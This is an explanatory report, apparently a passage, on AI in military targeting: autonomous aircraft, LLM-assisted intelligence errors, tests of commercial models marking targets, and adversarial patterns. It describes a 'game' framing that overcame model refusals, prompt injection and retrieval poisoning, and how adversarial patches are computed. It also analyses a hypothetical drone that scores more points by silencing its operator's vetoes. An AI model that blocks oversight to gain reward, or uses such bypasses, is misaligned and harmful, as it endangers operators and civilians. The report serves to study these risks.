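Engineers can also enforce limits with programmed software that overrides the pilot, whether that pilot is a human or a learned agent. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that one version passed all 14 of its test points on the X-62A in September 2024, including some where the pilot deliberately pushed against the limits. A human was flying, so the tests did not show how the software would handle a learned agent. In April 2026 the Air Force tested rules to keep autonomous aircraft within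 limits that users set, according to EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. This approach suits quantities such as height, load and distance, but it cannot rule out a harmful tactic that nobody has thought of.

The X-62A record is encouraging but narrow. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that its flights had not included real-world sensors, contested environments or uncooperative opponents. Later tests added sensors. In *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*, D'Urso (2026) reports that agents used live infrared data to make 27 intercepts in eight flights in April 2026.

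Systems with learned tactics are also becoming more involved in decisions about firing. The European defence company Helsing (2025) says its agent Centaur flew a Swedish Gripen E fighter and told the pilot when to fire at another aircraft beyond visual range. Centaur learned through self-play, in which an agent trains against copies of itself.

### The "rogue drone" that never flew

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. He said that the drone killed its human operator when the operator vetoed some strikes, and that after training penalised it for this, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the vetoes.

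No such simulation took place. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator* reports that Hamilton said he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. The Air Force also denied running any such test. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* reports that the Royal Aeronautical Society, which hosted the conference, published the correction on 2 June. The story is therefore not evidence that an AI system has behaved this way, although Hamilton maintained that the outcome was plausible.

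He was right about the incentive. Suppose a drone finds ten missile sites and earns one point for each one it destroys, but the operator vetoes three of the strikes. The drone scores seven points if it obeys and ten if it first stops the operator from sending vetoes. A two-point penalty for killing the operator still leaves eight, so the penalty has to exceed three points, and even then it would not deter the drone from destroying the tower. Awarding points only for strikes that the operator approved would remove the gain from blocking vetoes.

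The scenario also requires a strange design. The simulator would have to model the operator and the tower as destructible, and the drone would have to be able to fire without approval. The War Zone asked why anyone would deduct points for hitting friendly forces rather than block such strikes altogether. A programmed lock on the weapon would block them whatever the reward, as long as the agent could not bypass it.

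### Models that keep learning after release

The agents and models described so far were **frozen** in use, meaning their weights no longer changed. A **continual-learning** system keeps adjusting its weights with data it collects in the field. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, most AI systems are frozen, and the drones reported to have struck targets autonomously in Ukraine in 2026 were not adapting to battlefield data. Observers generally believe that most fielded weapons are also frozen, though manufacturers publish too little to confirm it.

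Learning in the field is attractive because frozen models do badly in conditions unlike their training data. But every update needs correct labels, and a drone over a battlefield has nobody on board to provide them. If it treats its own confident detections as correct, it will train itself to repeat its mistakes. For example, if it confidently mislabels a few tractors as armoured vehicles, the next update raises the "armoured vehicle" score for similar shapes. The drone then flags more tractors, and those become training examples too.

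Training on correctly labelled data can still make a system less accurate in some conditions. In the detector trials described in the previous section, extra training on civilian drone footage improved results from the air but worsened them at ground level. A weapon that adapts to one front could lose accuracy elsewhere without anyone testing for it. If each copy learns separately, the copies also diverge, and testing one becomes a less reliable guide to how the others will perform. Vignard warned in 2017 that systems whose learning is not "frozen" at deployment would complicate legal reviews of new weapons. An adversary can also use camouflage and deception to influence what such a system learns.

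Freezing a model's weights stops it learning during use, but a deployer can still replace them. Engineers on the X-62A programme loaded new agents from laptops beside the aircraft, and sometimes after take-off. Each version was a fixed file that somebody could test, but frequent replacement leaves less time for testing. The later section on testing and legal review covers how much a model can change before it needs new approval.

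An unchanged model can behave differently on new hardware. Lockheed's team ran identical networks with identical inputs on two types of graphics processor, and the outputs differed by about one part in a million, probably because of rounding. The agent acted 50 times a second, so the differences accumulated, and some wins became losses. The team dealt with this by training the agent with inputs truncated to six decimal places and actions truncated to two. A deployer who approves a model on one computer and fields it on a different one would need to check for the same effect.

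### Flash crashes, swarms and opposing defences

Two systems that each work as designed can still produce a bad result together. Vignard compares this with stock-market "flash crashes", in which trading algorithms react to each other faster than people can intervene. She also mentions two booksellers whose pricing programs raised the price of a biology textbook from under $40 to more than $23 million before anyone noticed.

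In a simplified version, one program always charges 1.3 times its rival's price, and the rival always charges 0.99 times the first program's price. Each rule looks sensible, but together they multiply both prices by 1.3 × 0.99, or about 1.29, every round. A book that starts at $40 passes $23 million after 53 rounds.

Vignard is concerned about a "flash conflict" between opposing military systems, which might start by accident or because an adversary triggered it. If one side's defences answer each strike with 1.2 times the force they detected and the other side's answer with 1.1 times, each exchange is 1.32 times as large as the last, and after ten rounds the force has grown about 16-fold. If the second factor is 0.8 instead, the exchanges shrink. The first side's software is identical in both cases, so testing it alone could not show whether the exchanges would grow or shrink, and the first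 side cannot include its opponent's defences in a test.

Experiments show that agents can each learn to pursue their own reward and end up worse off together. Dharna and colleagues recount work from 2018 on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. Agents that trained independently kept betraying each other. Agents whose training took account of how the opponent would learn from their moves discovered tit-for-tat, which cooperates until the other side betrays it. This two-choice game is much simpler than air defence.

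Systems on the same side can also clash. Vignard notes that a military buys from many suppliers, whose algorithms may interact in unforeseen ways and cause friendly fire. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since 20 types of system form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Using the same code everywhere would reduce such clashes, but any vulnerability would then exist in every weapon.

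Swarms, groups of drones that coordinate by reacting to each other, sharpen this trade-off. Suppose two drones must agree before either fires, and each wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless objects. If their errors are independent, both will flag the same harmless object only 0.04 percent of the time. If they share weights and see the object from similar angles, the figure could be close to 2 percent, and the second drone would add almost no protection. The second drone could even make errors more likely if a report from one drone lowers the threshold for its neighbours, because a single false detection could spread through the group. DARPA plans to use its converted F-16s to test several agents in flight (DARPA, 2026), which should provide some evidence about coordination.

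The analogy with markets holds best for systems that respond within seconds and without human approval, such as air defences in automatic mode, jammers and cyber operations. It is weaker for long-range strikes, because missiles take minutes to arrive and supplies run out. Human approval also slows the cycle, if the person has enough time and information to refuse.

In other ways, these interactions are harder to control in war than in a market. Stock exchanges can halt trading and cancel trades, as American exchanges did after the crash of May 2010, but no authority can stop both sides' weapons, and nobody can reverse a strike. Economists have many real crashes to study, whereas Vignard presents the flash conflict only as a possibility. The mechanism is sound, but there is no good basis for estimating how likely such a conflict is.

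### Surprise as cover for faults and tampering

Vignard's most original argument is about the people watching. She recalls the 2016 match in which AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, beat the champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game was so unconventional that Go players thought the person placing the stones might have made a mistake, one of AlphaGo's developers recalls in *AI Finds A Way*. The move turned out to be brilliant. The developer's colleagues watching from London spent an hour or two discussing what the plan could be, whereas an operator watching a weapon might have seconds.

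Operators who have seen odd moves turn out well learn not to worry about them, so they lose the warning sign that Vignard described and some of their ability to step in. Invented figures can illustrate how much this could matter. Suppose one weapon in 100 is faulty or compromised, and such a weapon does something visibly odd on 80 percent of its missions.

| How often a sound weapon behaves oddly | Chance that an odd weapon is faulty or compromised |
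|---|---|
| 1% of missions | 45% |
| 30% of missions | 2.6% |

In the first case, an operator should abort at once. In the second, 97 of every 100 alarms would be false, so an operator would usually be right to ignore them. An adversary who took control of the weapon could exploit the habit of ignoring alarms.

The argument applies only where odd behaviour is the operator's main source of information. A deployer could also record the sensor data and run it through a trusted copy of the same frozen model. If the copy makes the same strange move, the model probably produced it; if not, something has changed in the weapon. The comparison would have to allow for rounding differences like those Lockheed found. It would be much harder with a model that keeps learning, because the trusted copy would soon be out of date. It also would not detect sensor deception, because both copies would process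 the same false data.

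## Language models that advise on or choose targets

A language model may write the report that a commander receives about a target. The commander then has only the text to go on, whereas an operator watching a weapon can notice when it does something odd. Engineers train language models on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) says language models came into use for targeting later than machine vision, which the US Department of Defense has used for this purpose since 2021.

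Language models have quickly come into use in targeting. According to Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks, US forces in the war with Iran reportedly used the Maven Smart System together with Anthropic's Claude to identify priority targets and help choose munitions. The appeal is clear from Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* (2026), which reports that on some military and intelligence tasks, such as working out where people are from fragments of information, models could do what previously only a few highly trained experts could.

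### How a weak claim becomes a firm one

A language model can translate and summarise intercepted messages, combine them with other sources, rank possible targets and draft the report that goes to a commander. Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety researcher, told Democracy Now! that the reality is a series of systems rather than the single "AI killer robot" people tend to imagine. Each system works on the output of the one before, and the commander may see only the final output.

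A language model produces text one piece at a time, roughly a word, and the probability of a whole passage is a product:

probability of a passage = P(first word) × P(second word, given the first) × P(third word, given the first two) × …

Every term also depends on the prompt, which is the question plus any documents supplied with it. The product doesn't measure whether the passage is true. True statements often get a high probability because the training text contains many of them, but where the model lacks good information, a plausible invention can get a probability just as high. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) points out that these inventions, known as hallucinations, appear with the same confidence as facts.

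Software can reduce how much a language model invents by putting relevant records into the prompt, but the answer is only as accurate as the records. If a database still lists a building as part of a military base ten years after it became something else, the model will produce a fluent but wrong answer based on a genuine source.

Passing text from tool to tool can make either kind of error look better supported than it is. A tool may drop qualifications, so that "may be carrying" in a summary becomes "is carrying" in a report. An analyst may also count the same evidence twice. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a ship carries weapons parts, then gets a report that is nine times as likely to exist if the ship carries them as if it does not. The odds rise from 1:9 to 1:1, or 50 percent. If the analyst then mistakes a model's summary of that report for a second source,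 the odds rise to 9:1, or 90 percent, without any new evidence.

Readers could correct for this if reports marked which findings came from a model. A former senior military official told the NZ Herald that Israeli intelligence reports to senior leaders did not mark these findings, which made them hard to evaluate. An internal audit had found that some of the Israeli military's systems for processing Arabic failed to interpret key slang.

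### The Chinese cargo ship

In September 2026 CNN reported that an error of this kind had nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, which retells the CNN report in detail, dates the incident to the spring, during the war with Iran. An analyst at a special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and produced the false conclusion that the cargo included parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

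The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, which officials treated as regular intelligence. Armed personnel prepared to board, and military aircraft were already in the air. One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war". Shortly before the operation was due to start, officials examined the report more closely, found that a chatbot had helped to produce it and had misidentified the cargo, and called off the interception.

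The first use of AI produced the error, and the second removed the signs that the claim came from a chatbot. The military would probably not have launched aircraft because of an analyst's note about a chatbot's answer. Requiring analysts to label such findings would have taken almost no effort in this case, but CNN's sources said the military had no joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes in targeting, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. The sources also said that comparable errors had happened before.

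The account rests on four anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not comment. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government product. It is also unclear why officials took a second look. If a routine final check caught the error, the case is fairly reassuring, but if they found it by luck, that would suggest other false reports got through. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* notes that nobody has said which checks the report went through before it reached the people preparing the operation. Such checks matter more because so many personnel use chatbots. Over 1.3 million US defence personnel had used the department's GenAI.mil service, entering tens of millions of prompts in five months, so even one serious error per million prompts would mean dozens of errors.

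### The Vals AI tests

The ship case gives no error rate, but Vals AI, a San Francisco firm that evaluates AI models, published some relevant numbers on 17 November 2026. The summary of its *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), by Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov, states that models usually complied when asked to find people and targets in drone and satellite images, and often targeted civilians. The researchers tested 14 models in three scenarios, according to CNews' *ИИ-модели OpenAI, Anthropic и Google при тестировании наводили дроны на скорую* (2026) (in English, "AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google directed drones at an ambulance in tests").

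In one scenario, the models had to mark military targets in nearly 200 computer-generated drone views of soldiers, civilians, villages and ambulances on a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine. According to NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing*, Claude Opus 5.5 marked at least one target in 71 percent of its responses, Claude Fable 5.2 in 73 percent, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, in 79 percent, the highest figure NDTV gives.

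IBTimes UK's *Claude's Terrifying Drone Warfare Weakness Revealed* points out that these percentages count responses that contained any target and do not measure whether the choice was right. A response that marked only a tank counts the same as one that marked only an ambulance. The evidence on protected people comes from individual responses, which show that such errors happen but not how often. Opus 5.5 drew boxes around ambulances, medical staff and, in a single scene, 14 civilians, and several models marked soldiers who were surrendering.

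One way to measure targeting errors is to look at which targets a model chooses. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) does this for language models that act as agents in a simulated conflict over several turns. The benchmark's measures include a civilian target rate and a separate rate for dual-use targets, which have both civilian and military functions.

In another of the Vals AI scenarios, a model reported whether people were visible below a drone. When it answered "yes", it received an image of the same place after an air strike, and then the next view. Most models kept reporting. In the parts of their written reasoning that Vals AI published, Kimi K3.1 Pro wrote "Must not overthink safety", and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash noted an apparent scene with casualties, then wrote "that's fine, just report". Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra refused after several steps, but continued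 to the end when the prompt described the task as a game.

The satellite scenario used real photographs of Minab, the Iranian city where a US missile hit a school on the first day of the war. The photographs dated from 2024 and 2025 and showed a wall between the school and the neighbouring military compound, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*. Models had to give coordinates or draw boxes, and the researchers counted the school as marked if a box covered the building or a point fell inside its outline. The table includes figures for the OpenAI models from Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială ar putea încurca civilii cu țintele militare* ("Artificial intelligence could confuse civilians with military targets").

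| What the researchers counted | Model | Plain request | Described as a game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any target marked in drone images | GPT-6 Astra | 6% | 92% |
| Any target marked in drone images | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 36% | 82% |
| Minab school marked | Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 72% |
| Minab school marked | Three OpenAI models | 0% each | 28%, 34% and 41% |

The zeros in the last row probably do not reflect good judgement, because OpenAI's models mostly refused or returned empty lists when asked plainly. Once the game description got them to answer, they marked the school in about a third of trials. For Opus 5.5, the game description made no clear difference. It marked the school in 22 of 32 trials with one prompt and 23 of 32 with the other, and with so few trials the true rate for either could plausibly be anywhere from about 50 to 80 percent.

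Some of the marks may also reflect careless drawing, because a large box around the compound could also cover the school. The photographs alone may not be enough to identify a school. Human analysts' scores on the same images would help show how much of the error comes from the model rather than the task.

These tests suggest that refusals are a weak commercial safeguard against misuse. One sentence about a game usually overcame them, no automatic filter blocked any request, and restyling the images to look like game graphics cut Opus 5.5's refusal rate in one sequence from about 90 to 20 percent. A military that wants help with targeting would not want the model to refuse. It would care more that a sentence unrelated to the image's contents can change the list of targets, since real prompts contain many such sentences.

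A model's answers can also change from one version to the next. In the satellite scenario, Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, marked at least one target in 6 percent of responses and Opus 5.5 did so in 92 percent, while the figure for xAI's Grok models fell from 44 to 13 percent. Jaff and Ozerov link Claude's rise to a new version of the document that sets out how Claude should behave, which they say dropped an earlier emphasis on peacefulness. The timing is consistent with this, but much else changes between versions of a model. A deployer who approved a targeting tool with one version could not assume that the next would give similar answers.

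It is uncertain how far these results apply to military systems. The tests covered commercial models, not versions that companies might supply to armed forces, and the models marked images without deciding on strikes, according to UA.News' *Vals startup finds AI can be induced to label civilians as targets*. Anthropic's spokesperson called the results unacceptable but said that they assess image recognition, not competence in any real military operation. A military would also supply maps, records and other intelligence, which could correct or cause mistakes about a building. However, a former senior US official described internal government tools as mostly copies of commercial ones "with lipstick", according to 24ur, a Slovenian news site. If so, those tools probably have the same weaknesses, even if the exact percentages differ.

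Large models are also too slow, and drones' computers too limited, for most real-time use on board. The researchers thought a more immediate risk was that someone would use these models to label large amounts of combat video as training data for smaller targeting models. A drone's targeting model could then learn a language model's mistakes about ambulances, even with no language model on board.

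### What is known about the Minab strike

The school in the test photographs was the Shajareh Tayyebeh school, next to a Revolutionary Guard facility. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) reports that Bellingcat, an open-source investigation group, used video and satellite images to identify the missile as an American Tomahawk. The number of deaths is less certain. The Asser Institute gives at least 175 and Arab News at least 168. Amnesty International reported 156, including 120 children, from Iranian data that nobody could verify independently. In all three accounts, most of the dead were children.

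The United States has not disclosed whether it used AI in the strike. Many news reports say it did, some more carefully than others. In September, Bloomberg blamed the strike partly on poor intelligence, old images and "an overreliance on AI", and reported that some personnel involved had trusted Maven too much when choosing targets. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. ČT24, a Czech news channel, states as fact that the system missed that the school had been separated from the military site around 2016.

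These reports do not necessarily contradict the preliminary military finding, described earlier, which blamed an outdated database entry. Maven could have presented the old entry as a current target, and an officer could have approved it because it came from Maven. But nobody has published what the software displayed or what the officers checked, so the evidence does not establish that AI chose the school. The test results show that Claude can mistake this school for a target in a photograph, but they do not show that anyone asked it to examine one when choosing the target.

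People had other chances to catch the mistake. The headline of The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* refers to a missed note that one target was a school. In the article, Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Maven, says a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He described targeting as a career field that had withered over two decades. Some targeting experts suggest automatically checking target lists against public maps, which could have flagged the school for a person to review.

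### Why reviewers accept wrong advice

Automation bias, or misplaced trust in a machine's output, could explain both an officer who approved an old database entry and an analyst who did not question a chatbot. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured it in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students monitored a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right and some without one. When the aid failed to report an event, students using it missed the event 41 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for students without one. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, even though reliable instruments in front of them contradicted it.

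If target reviewers did no better than the students, and 50 of every 1,000 proposed targets were wrong, about 33 of the wrong ones would get through. Officers have more training and far more at stake, so they may do better, but they may also have less to check against. The students could have looked at the instruments, while a commander who has only the finished report has nothing to compare it with. Human Rights Watch warns that the person using an AI system may be unable to see that its inference is unreliable.

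Speed makes checking even harder. ČT24, citing the Financial Times, reports that in American exercises with Maven, someone had to approve a target every 3.6 seconds, and that 20 soldiers did targeting work that took 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. At that rate, even if all 20 soldiers did nothing but review targets, each would have 72 seconds per target.

### Planted documents and instructions

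An adversary can exploit this trust without breaking into anything, by leaving text where a language model will read it. Some planted text is false evidence, such as an invented article about a ship's cargo. Other text contains instructions, such as to leave a certain site out of a summary, which is known as prompt injection. It works because the model receives the user's question and the documents as one stream of text and cannot reliably distinguish commands from material it should only read. A later section covers a separate route, tampering with the model's training data.

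Chatbots repeat false claims often enough to matter. In June 2025 NewsGuard (2025), a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested 11 chatbots on false claims that were spreading online. Of 330 answers, 94 (28 percent) repeated false information, 198 rebutted it and 38 gave no real response. The most widely repeated claim was that a Chinese military cargo plane had secretly flown into Iran, which is close to the later error about the Chinese ship. Newer chatbots may do better.

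People have already started to publish material for chatbots to find. Arab News describes media investigations that accuse Israel of funding fake think tanks, with AI-generated papers credited to invented authors, to shape how chatbots answer questions about Gaza.

An adversary can change a language model's answers by adding a few false documents to the collection it searches. In *PoisonedRAG* (2025), Zou, Geng and colleagues added five false texts per question to collections of millions of documents, and the language models that searched those collections gave the planted answer about 90 percent of the time. The researchers knew the questions in advance and wrote the texts so that the search would find them. An adversary who could not predict an analyst's question would succeed less often, but some questions, such as "what is this ship carrying?", are not hard to predict.

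*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports evidence on planted instructions from a public competition in which participants made 1.8 million attempts to manipulate 22 AI agents. More than 60,000 attempts, about 3 percent, made an agent break its rules. Even this low rate is a risk, because anyone who publishes documents online can keep trying, as the participants could. The agents did commercial tasks, not military ones.

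Keeping the model on a classified network would block many of these attempts, as long as the model reads only classified material. The chatbot in the ship case also drew on public sources, so anyone able to publish a web page might have influenced it. CNN reported no sign that anyone did. But an analyst would find it hard to tell a planted claim from an ordinary hallucination unless the system had kept the documents it used for its answer. With those documents, a reviewer could check whether five apparent sources all came from the same original.

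### Human approval and the call for a moratorium

The US military's answer to these problems is that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", in the words of Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign against Iran. He also said that AI tools had cut processes from hours or days to seconds. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg, in a report carried by NDTV, that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

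The same report describes a revision of US targeting doctrine that was approved in April 2026 without public disclosure. The revision envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems. It also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. One of CNN's sources complained that there was "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian deaths or strikes on friendly forces.

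Human Rights Watch wants states to stop basing targeting decisions on any AI system, including generative AI, until they have safeguards in place. These include meaningful human control at a speed people can keep up with, and outputs that people can explain and trace. The organisation argues that armed forces are using the battlefield as a testing ground, and that a military that chooses a faster method cannot then use lack of time as an excuse for skipping precautions. A later section covers what the law requires of a commander who relies on such advice.

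The strongest objection to a moratorium is that human error and outdated databases also lead to civilian deaths. If the preliminary finding about Minab is right, a moratorium would have left the false entry in place. It might still have helped by slowing the campaign, which would have given officers more time to check each target. Nobody can know whether they would have used that time to look at a recent photograph. The case for a moratorium is stronger for drafting and merging tools that do not record their sources, because nobody can review their output properly, even with more time.

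## Objects and signals made to deceive the model

Target recognition models work on images and other sensor data. An adversary can deceive them without altering the weapon's software by using an **adversarial input**, an object, image or signal deliberately made to cause errors in a model's output. *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (Kwik, 2024) compares adversarial inputs with older countermeasures such as smokescreens, thermal camouflage and jamming. A smokescreen exploits a laser-guided bomb's need for a clear line of sight, and an adversarial input similarly exploits a model's reliance on cues from its training data, some of which mean nothing to a person.

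*The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich* (Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini, 2022) takes its title from an early experiment in which slight changes to photographs of school buses made a network label them as ostriches. In another, researchers used a cheap projector to change the light on a stop sign so slightly that people would hardly notice, and an AI system read the sign as a 30-mph speed limit.

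### How a small change produces a wrong answer

Training keeps the images fixed and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. An adversary does the reverse, keeping the weights fixed and adjusting the image to increase the loss. Given an image *x* with the correct label *y*, the adversary looks for the change δ that

maximises loss(*x* + δ, *y*), with the size of δ no larger than ε

The limit ε keeps the change small enough that a person would not notice it or would still recognise the object.

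Small changes to an image can be enough to deceive a model because their effects add up across many numbers. Suppose a model's raw output for "tank" is 1 higher than its output for "truck", as in the earlier example. The image has 100,000 brightness values between 0 and 1, and raising any one of them by 1 would widen or narrow that gap by 0.001. Changing one value by 0.01 therefore moves the gap by only 0.00001. But if the adversary changes all 100,000 values by 0.01, each in the direction that narrows the gap, the gap shrinks by 100,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 1 and disappears. Any further change in the same direction makes the output for "truck" higher. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the gap by about 0.003.

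The **decision boundary** between two classes consists of the images for which their scores tie. A photograph can look like an obvious tank to a person and still lie close to this boundary. Real networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but *A Review of Vision-Based Vehicle Detection for UAV-Based Traffic Monitoring* (2026) reports that Goodfellow and colleagues blamed the weakness on the networks' largely linear behaviour.

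With a printed pattern, the adversary can use any colours a printer can reproduce, but only within a small area, known as a patch.

### Patterns that survive a change of view

To edit an image, an adversary needs access to it after the camera has taken it, and anyone with that much access to a weapon could usually do more harm in other ways. On a battlefield it is easier to change the scene in front of the camera, for example with a printed pattern. But printers alter colours, sunlight washes them out, distance blurs fine detail and a change of angle distorts the whole pattern. Early adversarial images often stopped working after such changes.

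Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, addressed this by including the changes in the calculation. Instead of maximising the loss for one view, they looked for a δ that

maximises the average, over many random conditions *t*, of loss(*t*(*x* + δ), *y*)

Each *t* simulates one combination of angle, distance, lighting and camera noise. The researchers used a version of this formula that raises the score of a chosen wrong class. They 3D-printed a turtle with a surface pattern meant to make a standard image classifier label it "rifle", and took 100 photographs of it from various viewpoints. The classifier labelled it "rifle" in 82 photographs, gave another wrong label in 16 and labelled it a turtle in 2. It labelled an unaltered printed turtle correctly every time.

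The method worked less well on a baseball designed to be classified as an espresso. The classifier labelled it an espresso in 59 of 100 photographs, gave another wrong label in 31 and correctly labelled it a baseball in 10. Both experiments assumed full access to the classifier, and neither tested the distances at which a drone searches for targets.

Averaging over many conditions also weakens the pattern, because one design has to suit them all. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, measured this in simulated views of vehicles from almost straight above. They used a model that labels every pixel, and counted the vehicle pixels outside the pattern that it no longer labelled as vehicle. A pattern fitted to a single image made the model miss 47 percent of these pixels. A pattern that had to work on every vehicle,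 height and position made it miss 6.5 percent, or 3 percent when restricted to printable colours. Pictures of a vehicle vanishing from a model's output may therefore show patterns that would work only on that one image.

### Hiding, inventing and relabelling objects

An adversary may want to hide a real target, create a false one or make the model assign a particular wrong class. Forcing a particular class is the hardest, because only one wrong answer counts as success. The classifier misclassified the turtle in 98 photographs but labelled it "rifle" in only 82 of them, and for the baseball the figures were 90 and 59.

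Whether it is harder to hide a real target than to create a false one depends on the system. To hide a vehicle from a camera that takes many pictures, a pattern must work in nearly all of them. If it works in three frames out of four and the frames are independent, the vehicle stays hidden through ten frames only about 6 percent of the time. The real figure would be higher because successive frames look alike, and a tracker that requires several detections in a row might still lose the vehicle. A false target must also persist across frames, and it must belong to a class that the weapon is set to strike.

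The Lieber Institute's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024), also by Kwik, describes military reasons for each aim. Soldiers could wear patterns that make them invisible to an autonomous tank or make it classify them as Red Cross staff. An adversary could make the deployer's own tanks look hostile, or fill a surveillance picture with imaginary civilians so that a lawful strike seems excessive. The article opens with a fictional story in which sentry guns shoot villagers carrying turtle figurines, which an opponent has handed out to discredit the guns' owner. It also discusses who would be legally responsible.

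The turtle scenario would be difficult to carry out. The opponent would need a pattern made for the guns' particular model. The pattern would have to produce one specific wrong class, which is the hardest of the three aims, and do so on small objects that people carry at all angles and partly cover with their hands. A cruder version, in which the guns only sometimes report something armed, would be easier and could still kill people.

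### What the adversary has to know

An adversary can calculate a deceptive pattern most easily with **full access** to the model, including its weights, because they can then work out exactly how each pixel affects the loss. With **query access**, the adversary can only submit images and observe the outputs, so they need many more attempts. Without either, the adversary can build a pattern against a similar model and hope that it **transfers**, meaning that it also works on the real one. Patterns can transfer because models trained on similar data often learn similar cues.

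Evidence is mixed on whether a pattern made to deceive one model also deceives another. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021) cites findings that patterns made for one common detector, YOLOv2, do not work well against another, Faster R-CNN. *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues, 2020) cites a different team whose clothing patterns did transfer between those two families of detector. Shrestha and colleagues compared two simulated models that shared part of their design. Against the first model, the pattern made for it succeeded 15.2 percentage points more often than a plain decal of the same size, and the pattern made for the second succeeded 6.0 points more often. Against the second model, the gains over the decal were 5.6 points for its own pattern and 3.2 for the other.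 They made each pattern only once, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but patterns lost roughly half of their effect when used against the other model.

An adversary may be able to get full access to a military model by capturing a weapon that carries it. Investigators found no encryption on the computer module of the Molniya drone, so anyone who recovers a drone that failed to explode may be able to copy its model. Cheap weapons deployed in large numbers will often be captured, and many probably use detectors adapted from open-source ones. Frequent retraining offers some protection because it makes the adversary's copy out of date, although patterns designed to deceive the old version may partly work on the new one.

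### Printed patterns seen from the air

Adhikari and colleagues, at TNO and partner institutions, tested patches meant to hide aircraft from a detector that searches overhead images. They pasted the patches into about 850 test images and compared them with same-sized patches of random noise, because covering part of an aircraft with any pattern makes it harder to detect. They measured average precision, counting the detections on unaltered images as 100 percent.

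| Patch | Average precision with random noise | Average precision with the designed pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Large, on the aircraft | 52.3% | 5.6% |
| Small, on the aircraft | 94.0% | 37.8% |
| Large, beside the aircraft | 99.0% | 83.3% |

The most impressive result came from the small patch, which covered about 1 percent of the box around each aircraft. At that size, random noise had almost no effect on the detector, but the designed pattern removed most of its performance. The team did not print the patches but expected printed ones to work similarly.

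Du and colleagues printed patterns designed to deceive a detector, put them on the roofs of three cars or on the ground around them, and filmed the cars from a tenth-floor balcony 40 metres up and from a drone at 60 metres. The detector's score for whether an object was present fell by an average of 25 to 80 percent, depending on the car, the light and the position of the pattern. If a car normally scores 0.9, an 80 percent fall leaves 0.18, which is below the detector's threshold of 0.5, but a 25 percent fall leaves 0.68, so the detector still reports the car.

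These conditions favoured the adversary, because Du and colleagues had full access to the detector and designed the patterns using images of the same street and car park. They did not film the cars with random patterns, which makes the smaller reductions hard to interpret. Some of the outdoor effect may have come simply from having a large sheet of paper on the roof. In their digital tests, random patterns lowered the score by 22 to 51 percent, compared with 71 to 88 percent for the best of the designed patterns.

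*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) reports similar digital results. An adversarial roof pattern cut the detector's average precision from 56 to 6 percent, but a random pattern also cut it to 20 percent. The paper's outdoor results are those Du and colleagues had already published, not results from a second trial.

*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022, mainly at RAND, an American research organisation) tested printed patterns designed to deceive object detectors. In the Californian desert, the researchers fixed the patterns to the roof of a Jeep or laid them along its route, and filmed with a drone from up to about 120 metres. Digital versions had reduced one detector's precision from 0.71 to 0.02 and another's from 0.45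 to zero, but the printed versions did not work as intended in any frame.

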